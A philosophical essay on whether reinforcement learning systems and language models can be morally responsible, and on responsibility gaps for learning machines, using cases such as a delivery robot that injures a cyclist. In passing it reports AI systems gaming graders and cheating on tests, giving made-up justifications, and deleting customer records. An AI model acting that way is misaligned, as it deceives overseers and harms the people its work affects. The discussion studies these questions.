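Consciousness is harder to test for. Dung assumes that a system can act intentionally without being conscious, but acknowledges that this is controversial. Ordinary cases suggest that some intentional actions don't require awareness at the time. A driver deep in conversation may stop at a red light and not remember it a minute later, even though she stopped on purpose and because the light was red. Defenders of the consciousness requirement can answer that she, unlike any planner, is a conscious person who could have paid attention to the light.

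Suppose two planners carry out exactly the same search, but only one is conscious. After the devaluation, both take the 1 because they represent that waiting now leads to nothing. Since the explanation is the same for both, it is hard to see why only one of them had a reason. Someone who thinks reasons require consciousness could deny that two such systems are possible, or insist that the entries in a table are not *about* anything unless they mean something to someone. Even if that view is wrong, whether anything matters to the system, including getting the 10, may depend on whether it is conscious. That seems more relevant to blame and punishment than to whether the system had a reason to wait.

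## Whether a reinforcement learning system can itself be morally responsible

The planner that takes the 1 as soon as the prize disappears may have a reason for doing so, but this doesn't mean it deserves praise. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise, blame or punishment for an action, and some agents lack it. Dogs and very young children are the standard examples. Suppose a vase lies in pieces on the floor, and one of the following knocked it over:

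| Culprit | Caused the harm | Agent | Accountable | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gust of wind | Yes | No | No | No |
| A dog chasing a ball | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A two-year-old reaching for biscuits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A guest who leaned on a shelf with a hidden fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A guest who threw the vase in a temper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent is accountable, in this sense, if others can reasonably ask it to justify what it did, and blameworthy if it did wrong and has no good answer. The guest who leaned on the shelf owes the owner an explanation, and her explanation shows that she isn't to blame, but nobody can expect an explanation from the dog. Parents may ask a two-year-old why she did it, mostly to teach her that people ask such questions, but they will expect a real answer when she is ten.

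The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes excuses from exemptions. A guest who causes an accident may have an excuse for it, but she can still be blamed for the next one. A dog or a child is exempt from blame altogether, at least for now. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in 1962 that people take an "objective attitude" towards exempt agents, seeing them as something to manage, cure or train. Engineers already take this attitude towards RL systems. Whether they are right depends on what responsibility requires.

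### The usual conditions

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Disputes about machines often concern two further requirements, which some philosophers treat as part of control or knowledge and others list separately.

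1. **Control.** The action must come from the agent's own decision-making and not from, say, hypnosis.
2. **Knowledge.** The agent must know what it is doing or be in a position to find out. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion is not to blame if she had no reason to expect one.
3. **Sensitivity to moral reasons.** The agent must be able to recognise that an action would be wrong, and to refrain for that reason.
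4. **Being a fitting target.** Blame, and the resentment that often goes with it, must make sense as a response to this agent.

Control may not require that the agent could have done something else. In an example by Harry Frankfurt, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones wavers. Jones performs it on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute the example, but Fischer and Ravizza built an influential theory on it. On their view, a person has the necessary control if the process behind her action is her own and responds to reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern.

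The language model that deleted a customer's records could plausibly meet the first two conditions. It selected the command, and it might well have selected another if its instructions had forbidden deletion. If its input stated that the command was permanent and that the file held customer records, it also had the relevant information. The third condition is harder for it to meet.

### Moral agency without a mind

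Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency broadly enough to include machines. They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. On their account, it only has to interact with its environment, change its state without an outside stimulus, adapt the rules by which it changes, and be able to do good or evil.

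"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) describes two carers in a hospital, one who kills a patient and one who cures a patient. Both respond to the patient's condition, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. One carer is human and the other is a machine. The paper argues that if an observer who sees only these facts can't tell which is which, she has no grounds for calling only one of them a moral agent.

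Whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on what the observer can see. Donald Michie's Menace, a machine from around 1960, did reinforcement learning without a computer. It learned to play noughts and crosses using some 300 matchboxes, one for each position. The beads in a box stood for possible moves, and the operator drew one at random. After a loss he removed the beads he had drawn, and after a draw or a win he added more of the same kind. Someone who watches a long series of games sees Menace change how it plays, so it counts as adaptive. Someone who can also see into the boxes finds one fixed rule for drawing and replacing beads, so at that level of description Menace is not an agent.

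Floridi and Sanders do not want anyone to blame Menace. They call such a system "accountable" for harm, but they mean only that it is the source of the harm, not that it owes others a justification. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which does good without being responsible for it. The appropriate response to a harmful machine is to repair it, isolate it or delete it.

This is a good reason to investigate the system itself as well as the people behind it, but the system, like the dog, remains exempt from blame. Under the adaptability requirement, an RL system that kills patients while learning is a moral agent, but oddly, it seems to stop being one if its engineers freeze its policy, even if it keeps killing patients in the same way.

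### Corporations as a precedent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that an artificial system could in principle be responsible in the full sense. He uses the corporation as a precedent. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Many theorists conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible, in addition to its staff. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, likewise argues that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members.

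On List's account, an entity must meet three conditions to be fit to be held responsible: it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it has the information it needs to do so, and it controls which option it takes. A machine that doesn't meet them isn't responsible even when no human is, just as a hurricane isn't to blame for the damage it does. Some companies qualify because they have procedures, such as ethics committees, for making moral judgements and acting on them. List borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that others can challenge with moral reasons and that can give reasons in return. A dog is not conversable, though people can influence it in other ways.

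Since List regards a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, he sees no barrier in principle to a conversable machine, though in 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison, arguing that corporations and AI agents are too different for one to serve as a model for the other. One difference is that a company can respond to moral reasons because its employees can. List replies that conversability matters at the level of the whole entity, however it comes about. That seems right, but it means the corporate case shows only that responsible agents need not be individual humans, and not that a responsible agent can be built without any humans in it.

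It is also not obvious how to build a moral agent. List suggests training a self-driving car on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. This is supervised learning, so on Butlin's view it would not make the car an agent, let alone a moral one. List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or someone else assumes liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality.

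Today's language models can discuss the ethics of deleting a file at length, so they seem far more conversable than anything List was considering. But a responsible system must also act on its moral judgements. The late version of OpenAI's o3, for instance, kept or broke a promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. A person who kept promises on that basis would be responding to an incentive and giving little weight to the promise itself. Other models, or the same model after safety training, may do better. Researchers could test this by varying the moral facts while holding the expected reward fixed.

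### Suffering, understanding and answering

Whether it makes sense to punish a machine that feels nothing depends on what punishment is for. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that its only legitimate purpose is to change future conduct, and that the responsible agent is whoever the punishment needs to influence. On this view, an RL system that is still learning looks like an ideal candidate for responsibility, since a lower reward reliably changes what it does. But a dog would also qualify, and a system with a frozen policy would not, because no reward will change it. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace objects that such accounts leave out the attitude involved in blame, which is a response to what a particular agent has already done.

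Other philosophers think that resenting someone includes believing that they deserve to suffer. If they are right, resenting a system that can't suffer is a mistake, like fearing something harmless. In the training methods common for language models, a negative reward only scales a change to the weights, so calling it a punishment, as engineers sometimes do, doesn't make it suffering. But people also blame companies, which can't suffer either, so this objection counts more against retribution than against blame in general. It would no longer apply if some future system could suffer.

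Véliz (2021) goes further and argues that a system without feelings can't act for moral reasons, because it doesn't value anything, even if it has a list of values with a number beside each. She compares algorithms to moral "zombies", beings that behave like people but have no experiences. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it.

Her argument rests on the claim that caring about others requires feeling something, though not necessarily the particular harm one causes. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to burn people by drawing on experiences of fear, grief or disappointment, whereas a system without any experiences has nothing to draw on. The claim is plausible for humans, but a defender of List could reply that a system which reliably refrains from harm because it is harm has all the moral sensitivity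 that responsibility requires.

Another objection is that machines can't answer for what they do. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (Rigley, 2022) summarises the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, who takes responsibility to mean owing others a justification. He argues that a machine asked why it did something can at best supply the causes of its output, which don't justify anything. Rigley suspects that Heinrichs is too pessimistic about future systems, and language models now produce justifications on request. But it is doubtful whether the reason a model gives is the one it acted on. If a model's stated reason for deleting records is to protect customers' privacy, an engineer can rerun the task with records that contain nothing private. If the model deletes those too, the stated reason was probably made up. People also invent justifications,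 but they can usually act on the reasons they sincerely give.

Behdadi and Munthe suggest that the debate should turn from minds and metaphysics to the more practical question of how far people should include artificial systems in practices such as holding someone responsible. The answer can then differ from one practice to another. For example, an operator can sensibly ask a language model to explain a deletion and then correct the model, even if resenting it would be a mistake.

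### Sripada's argument

All these objections concern abilities that a better machine might acquire. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, argues that no improvement of this kind would help, because the trouble lies in reinforcement learning itself. He calls his conclusion "RL incompatibilism". The argument has three premises:

1. A designer or biology fixes an RL agent's reward function in advance. The function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.
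2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently can select only the actions that this function favours.
3. The agent can't revise the function through its own learning.

Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function isn't morally responsible for the bad things it does.

His example for the second premise is an agent that gets a reward for cheese and none for grapes. It may reach the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which way leads to the cheese. But "knowingly" means with accurate estimates of value and "competently" means without error, so a knowing and competent agent in state $s$ selects

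$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q^*_R(s,a)$$

where $Q^*_R$ gives the true value of each action under the reward function $R$. If cheese is worth 10, grapes are worth 0 and each is one step further on, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the two routes are worth 9 and 0. The agent goes for the cheese. Replace cheese with cruelty and grapes with kindness, and the agent can be kind only by mistake.

The third premise follows from how learning works. An RL algorithm needs a measure of success, which the reward function provides. Learning changes the policy so that it does better by this measure, and the algorithm has no other standard by which to judge the measure itself. Sripada points out that machine-learning algorithms in general adjust a model to fit an objective that they don't learn.

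One older argument against responsibility begins with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Another comes from Galen Strawson, who holds that to be responsible for an action, one must first be responsible for the preferences behind it, which leads to a regress. Sripada wants to show what is troubling about these arguments without relying on either claim, by pointing to one specific part of the agent that the agent can't choose or change.

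He does not appear to have published the argument as a paper, though he has published on the idea that human decision-making works in a similar way.

### Five ways out

A larger and more sophisticated agent would have the same problem as the one in this small example. Sripada accepts that a complex RL agent can deliberate, plan and exercise self-control. But it does all of this to serve the same function, so planning further ahead would only make a cruel agent more effective at being cruel.

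Adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the agent follows its learned policy with probability 0.9 and does something else with probability 0.1. It will now sometimes be kind, but only by chance, not because of anything it understands or wants.

Even an agent that learned its reward function would need some way of telling better functions from worse ones. Sripada argues that this is a higher-order reward function, which someone has also fixed in advance. If the higher-order function rewards profit, the agent will adopt whichever aims are most profitable, and it can't knowingly and competently adopt any others.

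A more interesting proposal is to reward the agent for doing "whatever morality requires" and give it the ability to work out what that is. It might start with the principle that it may deceive others when this serves its interests, ask whether it could will that everyone act this way, and reject the principle because it could not. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* notes that RL agents are rational only in the narrow sense of being efficient at achieving specified goals, and this proposal is meant to direct that ability towards morality. Sripada responds with a "devilish" counterpart whose goal is to do whatever its selfish interests require. It can follow the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion, but that conclusion won't motivate it.

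This answer works for the devilish agent. It is much less clear that it works for the other agent, which responds to moral reasons and can correct its own principles. If that agent harms someone, it does so through ignorance or error, and people sometimes blame each other for careless errors. Sripada could say that this agent is only lucky to have the target it has. But he states his conclusion for all RL agents, while the three premises concern an agent that has a bad reward function and knows what it is doing, so he needs a further argument.

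The last proposal compares rewards to the starting beliefs in Bayesian reasoning. Two people may begin with very different probabilities for a hypothesis, but enough evidence will bring them to agree as long as neither starts at 0 or 1. Agents with different rewards might likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada replies that the comparison matches the wrong parts. A Bayesian's probabilities change with experience, so they correspond to an RL agent's value estimates and policy. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which those probabilities are judged, and evidence doesn't change that standard. Q-learning supports his reply, because two Q-learners that start with different estimates will converge if they explore enough, but two with different reward functions will learn different things however long they train.

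### Whether a compatibilist would accept the conclusion

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, and many of them think responsibility depends on being responsive to reasons. They can grant all three of Sripada's premises. Frankfurt's Jones couldn't have done otherwise and still seems responsible, so that an agent "can only" select certain actions doesn't settle whether it is responsible. Sripada relies on intuition to get from the premises to the conclusion, and compatibilists will question that step.

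According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, the hallmark of impaired control in addiction is that a person sincerely wants to quit but can't get herself to do it. Sripada's agent has no such conflict, because it does exactly what it aims to do. Its only possible excuse would be that it couldn't have acquired better aims.

Fischer and Ravizza would look at how the agent responds to reasons. The agent in the cheese example gives weight only to cheese, so they would agree that it isn't responsible. But a reward function can include more than one thing. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each pound it gains and loses 3 if it harms a stranger. It will harm someone for £10 (a net reward of 7) but not for £2 (a net reward of −1). It resembles a fairly selfish person who has some scruples, and compatibilists ordinarily blame such people. They could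 still deny that a penalty of 3 amounts to recognising harm as a moral reason, since a dog that avoids a scolding also responds to a penalty. But then the agent is excused because it lacks moral understanding, not because its reward function is fixed.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) gives compatibilists another reply. List argues that an AI system has free will if explaining its behaviour requires treating it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. The underlying algorithm doesn't have to be random. On this view, the cheese-seeking agent could have free will and still lack moral responsibility because it can't judge right and wrong.

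Some compatibilists may side with Sripada because of the agent's history. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an action be the agent's own, and an engineer who chooses what a system will care about somewhat resembles someone who brainwashes a person. Susan Wolf requires that an agent be able to form its values in light of what is true and good, and she doubts that people whose terrible childhoods destroyed that ability are fully responsible. An agent with a fixed and cruel reward function would presumably fail Wolf's test, but one that pursues whatever morality requires might pass, so her requirement again does not support the general conclusion.

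### Policies that do not pursue reward

The second premise also assumes that a trained agent pursues its reward, though a frozen policy no longer receives any. The CoinRun system, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, shows that the assumption can be false. Sripada could say that the system estimated value inaccurately and so didn't act knowingly, but this saves the premise only because of how he defines "knowingly". The premise then doesn't cover systems that skilfully pursue a goal their reward function doesn't contain, and many real systems may be like this.

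Sripada could restate the argument in terms of the goals that the policy learned in training, since the agent didn't choose those either. But the third premise would then be harder to defend, because learned goals can change even when the reward function doesn't. For example, the CoinRun system became much better at going to the coin when its training levels were more varied. The developers caused that change, so it isn't evidence that a system can revise its own goals for good reasons. The mathematics of reward doesn't rule out that a language model could do this, for instance by dropping a task when it learns that the task will hurt someone, but experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

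### If humans are reinforcement learners too

According to Butlin, the prevailing view among psychologists and neuroscientists who study agency is that people, like other animals, learn by reinforcement. If so, Sripada's argument applies to people as well. Sripada considers it an open empirical question whether humans are RL agents, but accepts that if they are, they are not truly responsible for what they do.

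In Sripada's theory, people are born with the basis for their attachments but learn from experience what to become attached to. Nobody is born with a reward for victories by the Detroit Lions, an American football team, but a child may be born disposed to enjoy company and displays of athletic skill, and become attached to the team by watching games with her father and his friends. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also makes the third premise hard to test. If a ruthless businessman gives away his fortune and spends the rest of his life nursing the sick, his deepest aims seem to have changed. Sripada can always say that some deeper basis stayed the same, and it isn't clear what evidence would show otherwise.

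Many philosophers are more confident that some people deserve blame for some cruelties than they are of the last step of Sripada's argument. If humans turn out to be reinforcement learners, these philosophers would conclude that reinforcement learners can be responsible. P. F. Strawson made a similar reply to arguments from determinism. People excuse someone who didn't know what she was doing, and exempt someone who can't take part in ordinary relationships, but a general theory of how human action comes about doesn't show that everyone is in one of these positions. Sripada can fairly answer that scepticism about responsibility was his point, and that strong confidence in the practice of blaming people doesn't justify it.

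The argument is of little use to someone who wants to blame people and exempt machines. If it succeeds and humans are reinforcement learners, it exempts both. If it fails, learning from reward doesn't exempt a machine, though the machine may still be exempt because it doesn't understand wrongdoing or can't answer for what it does.

People could give up blame and still respond to agents that cause harm. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame in the traditional sense, would keep some of the practice to protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve character. If a language model deleted customers' records, its operators could protect customers by taking away its permission to delete files, and retraining might serve some of the purposes of moral education, whether or not the model deserved either response.

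## Whether anyone is responsible for what a learning system does

If a machine that causes harm is exempt from blame, the obvious people to blame seem to be those who built it and put it to work. Some philosophers doubt that these people are responsible either, at least when the machine has learned to do something they couldn't have predicted. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions.

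Suppose a courier company buys a small wheeled robot to deliver parcels in a city. Its developer trained it by RL in a simulator, with a reward that depended only on parcels delivered per hour, and left the learning switched on so it could adapt to local streets. In its third week, the robot learns to cut across a cycle lane, which saves two minutes a trip. Nobody told it to do this. Two weeks later, before anyone at either company has noticed, it hits a cyclist, who breaks her wrist.

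### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. He starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other artefacts. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Operating instructions, or common knowledge in the case of candles, tell the owner what to expect and so pass control from the maker to him. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement:

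1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in light of them.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, so nobody is.

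Matthias mostly takes the fourth step for granted. That is safe enough for a delivery robot, though it may not be for a language model. He considers it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, and wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap.

He describes only one of his four main examples, a lift in an office tower, as using RL. The lift learns the building's traffic patterns, leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and makes him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The other examples are a Mars rover that learns which terrain is hard to cross but still falls into a hole, a classifier that looks for cancer cells, and an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. The dog learns by experimenting,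 so it is the closest of the four to the delivery robot.

The cancer classifier fits the argument poorly. Its designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. If a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis, the designers can justify it by saying that they foursaw such mistakes and had a good reason to accept them. This justification doesn't depend on any lack of control.

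Matthias singles out RL because he thinks it removes the boundary between training and use. The lift has to try things out in the building where it works, so some errors are part of its design, and the maker can't eliminate them without stopping the learning. The same is true of the delivery robot. But many developers freeze the policy before release, so Matthias's second premise covers fewer RL systems than he suggests, although a frozen policy can still do something surprising in a situation nobody tested.

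### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't mistaken its target. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

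The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but shells don't choose where to land. Sparrow argues that the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commanding officer responsible. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, and he doubts that anyone could punish it.

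Sparrow goes further than Matthias and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing enemies when no one can be responsible treats them "like vermin".

Sparrow also relies on a stronger kind of autonomy than Matthias does. Matthias requires only that people can't predict the machine, but Sparrow has in mind an agent that acts on ends it has in some sense chosen. The delivery robot's end, parcels per hour, was chosen by its developer, so the comparison with grown-up children doesn't fit. The developer is more like a parent who rewards a six-year-old only for speed and then sends him out to deliver the parcels by bicycle.

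### What each person controlled and knew

Four people had some part in the cyclist's injury. Two of them, the reward designer and the person who built the simulator, work for the developer. The third is head of operations at the courier company, which is the deployer, and the fourth is the user, a florist who booked the delivery.

| Person | Controlled | Knew | Could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
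| Reward designer | What counted as success | That the robot would favour anything that saved time | Which shortcuts the trained robot took |
| Simulator builder | Which hazards the robot met in training | That the simulator had no cyclists in it | Whether real delivery routes cross cycle lanes |
| Head of operations | Where the robot worked, whether it kept learning, and when to stop it | The local streets | The record of its routes, which showed the crossings for two weeks |
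| Florist | The address and the time | That a robot would bring the flowers | Almost nothing |

The florist is not to blame. The designer had no say over the streets, the simulator builder didn't set the reward, and the head of operations didn't understand how the robot learned. But each of these three could have done something that would probably have prevented the injury, without having to predict this particular collision.

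Users aren't always as innocent as the florist. Someone who gives a task to a language model with access to her company's files can tell it to hurry, to skip confirmations or to get a result by any means available. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to such agents, on the grounds that no user, developer or deployer has complete control over them. One action may result from the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model has written and replies from other programs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may be spread so thinly that it loses its force, and that some agents may have no human operator at all.

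Responsibility cannot require complete control, however, since nobody has that over a car, a dog or an employee. Nor does the number of people involved automatically reduce anyone's responsibility. If two night guards fall asleep and a burglar walks in, each may be fully to blame. The practical problem is that each may have assumed the other was awake. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) therefore asks builders and deployers of AI agents to state at least what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures it will not catch.

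### What reinforcement learning adds

A reward function specifies what a robot should achieve and leaves the robot to learn how. This is the method's main attraction, since the designer may not know the best route herself. It also changes what counts as a mistake. A cancer classifier that gives a false alarm is wrong by the standard its designers set, but when the robot cuts across the cycle lane, it has improved by the only standard it has, which is the reward function.

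Suppose the robot delivers 5 parcels an hour by the long way and 6 by the short way, and each crossing of the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. The designer adds a penalty of $c$ for a collision, measured in parcels. Cutting across still pays whenever

$$6 - 6 \times \frac{c}{10{,}000} > 5, \quad \text{that is, whenever } c < 1{,}667$$

Even a penalty of 1,000 parcels would not make the long way more rewarding. The designer sets a penalty for injuries whether or not she thinks about it, and that penalty is zero if she leaves collisions out of the reward.

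This counts against the idea that RL simply takes responsibility away from designers. A designer who uses RL knows less about how her robot will behave, but she alone decides what counts as success for the robot, and everyone in her profession knows that learning systems find shortcuts. Rival companies' agents cheat at widely different rates on Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that developers can also do a lot to reduce cheating.

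Too narrow a range of training situations can make a policy fail even when the reward is right, as in CoinRun. A large penalty for hitting cyclists would have had no effect during training, because the simulator had no cyclists. The simulator builder may therefore bear more responsibility than the designer, even though the builder never specified a goal.

Leaving the learning switched on is a further decision. As Matthias says, a system that explores will make mistakes, but its developer can limit which kinds it makes. She could have let the robot experiment with the order of its deliveries and forbidden it to leave the pavement except at marked crossings. If she let it explore without limits on a public street, she partly chose the unpredictability that Matthias offers as an excuse.

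### Unpredictable in detail, foreseeable in kind

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for harms they couldn't predict in detail. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle. Once it leaves, she can't control it or predict exactly what it will do. She makes no effort to find out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the risk.

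Königs poses a dilemma for anyone who believes in responsibility gaps. If a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, the view is absurd. If it excuses only people who took proper care, believers need to say which behaviour would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. He thinks they haven't done so.

In the robot's case, the risk was also measurable. If the courier company runs 50 such robots for eight hours a day, they cross the lane 2,400 times a day. At 1 chance in 10,000 per crossing, they will hit someone about every four days on average, though nobody can predict whom or when. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't go wrong. But a person can be to blame for harm without knowing in advance who will suffer it, as when someone throws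 bricks off a roof into a busy street.

Nobody at the company knew the figure of 1 in 10,000, and it would have been hard to establish by waiting for collisions. A test with 300 crossings and no accident shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. But the crossings were easy to see in the route records from the first day the robot made them, and anyone who looked would have known enough to stop it.

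A foreseeable risk makes someone responsible only if it is specific enough for people to act on. "Something may go wrong" is true of every machine, and if foreseeing that were enough, every accident would be somebody's fault. "A robot rewarded only for speed will take unsafe shortcuts" is specific enough. Suppose instead that the robot learns to hum at a certain pitch because dogs then get out of its way, and one dog bolts and pulls its owner down a flight of steps. Suppose also that the developer had tested the robot among dogs and the company read the records every evening. This case is a much better candidate for a responsibility gap than the unsafe shortcuts are.

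Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), objects that Königs asks for the impossible, because nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. By "truly autonomous" he means that the machine's decisions are causally cut off from its makers, so a machine isn't autonomous in a particular deed if its manufacturer had some input into it. The delivery robot isn't autonomous in this sense, since its reward helped to produce the shortcut, and presumably neither is any other RL system that learned from a reward its developer wrote. Champagne's objection may support the idea of a gap for some imaginable machines, but it doesn't apply to the delivery robot.

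### Tracing blame back to the release

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but people still blame her because she could have decided not to drink or not to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, apply the same reasoning to machines, except that someone else made the earlier decision. They call designers, manufacturers and regulators "enablers" and argue that in every supposed responsibility gap, either an enabler is indirectly to blame or the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame.

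Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use a similar idea against Sparrow. Child soldiers can nearly make their own decisions, but this doesn't excuse the commanders who arm them. Letting a learner driver go out alone is negligent because she is only almost competent. The delivery robot is a learner in this sense, so the company was negligent to let it out alone.

Tracing has a limit. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that if nobody could have foreseen a system's fault, there may be nobody who bears indirect responsibility for it. The drunk driver knew that drinking makes driving dangerous. In the case of the dog, the chain of causes leads back to a developer who took reasonable care, and it would be unfair to blame her just because she is at the start of it.

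Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call that case an accident. They also think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can't be a reason to do what is impossible, so the definition contradicts itself. This argument works against their own definition but not against Königs's, on which a gap exists when the system's autonomy leaves no one responsible. That can happen, and whether to call it a gap or an accident is partly a matter of taste.

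Other definitions also compare the system with a human. If a courier on foot had frightened the dog on purpose to clear her way, she would be to blame, so blame seems to be missing when a robot does the same and nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the "anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that a robot that isn't a moral agent should be compared with a small child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler frightens a dog. That is fair, although the robot is doing a job usually done by an adult, and if a company gave that job to toddlers, people would closely question whoever made the decision.

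They prefer to talk about control gaps. A machine has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable, and its enablers have a duty to close the gap before anyone gets hurt. To explain how much risk is acceptable, Simpson and Müller compare machines to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", which specifies things such as the loads, temperatures and earthquakes it must withstand. If a seven-tonne lorry crosses a bridge marked for five tonnes and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. If it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to build for such floods could do more good elsewhere.

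Some products have to be judged over many cases. Simpson and Müller's example is a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets this standard. A city could set a maximum number of collisions per million kilometres for delivery robots, and one injured cyclist wouldn't show that a fleet had exceeded it. But the cyclist bears the risk while the courier company and the florist benefit, so it would be unfair for the company to set the limit alone. Simpson and Müller give that task to public regulators. Even if the fleet stayed within the limit, that wouldn't excuse the head of operations, who could have removed a known danger by reading a record she already had.

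### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens have proposed that if nobody would otherwise be responsible, a person can volunteer in advance to take the blame for whatever a robot does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can take responsibility for the harm just by performing a certain speech act, as they make promises by saying "I promise".

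Suppose that before the launch, the head of operations signs a statement accepting responsibility for everything the robots do. The cyclist then knows whom to approach, and the head of operations has a strong motive to read the route records. But her signature can't make her guilty of something she had no way to prevent, any more than a man who takes the blame for his brother's theft becomes a thief. Signing does give her a duty to answer for the harm, apologise and put things right. In the dog case, that may be all that anyone could reasonably want from her.

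The arrangement also depends on who signs. If the signer is a junior employee with no power to stop the robots, the company has found a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar danger, in which people put too much of the responsibility on the nearest human operator, much as a car's bodywork takes the force of a crash. A signature means most when the signer already has authority over the machine, but that person would often have been responsible without signing.

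### Whether a gap would do any harm

Königs grants that some responsibility gaps may remain, but he doesn't think they matter much. The usual worry is that people will stop taking care if they can't be blamed, punished or made to pay. Königs replies that gaps can only arise where people did take care, so a developer who cuts corners can still face all three.

This is convincing as long as outsiders can tell who was careful. If the courier company deletes its route records after a week, the head of operations may escape blame she deserves because the evidence is gone. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility gaps along roughly these lines, into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

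Königs also answers Sparrow. The accepted rules of war require armies to spare civilians, keep unintended harm in proportion and use the least harmful means. A weapon can comply with these rules or break them whether or not anyone is responsible for it. An army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people its weapons kill or observing a minute's silence. I doubt this would satisfy the families. Sparrow says relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened, and they can't learn that from a monument. But this is a demand for an explanation, and somebody may be able to give one even when nobody deserves blame.

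Champagne thinks Königs's position is contradictory. He argues that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, so nobody can admit that such gaps exist and remain unmoved. This argument seems to rely too much on the word "gap". Königs could instead say that occasionally nobody is to blame for what a robot does, and ask again what is so terrible about that.

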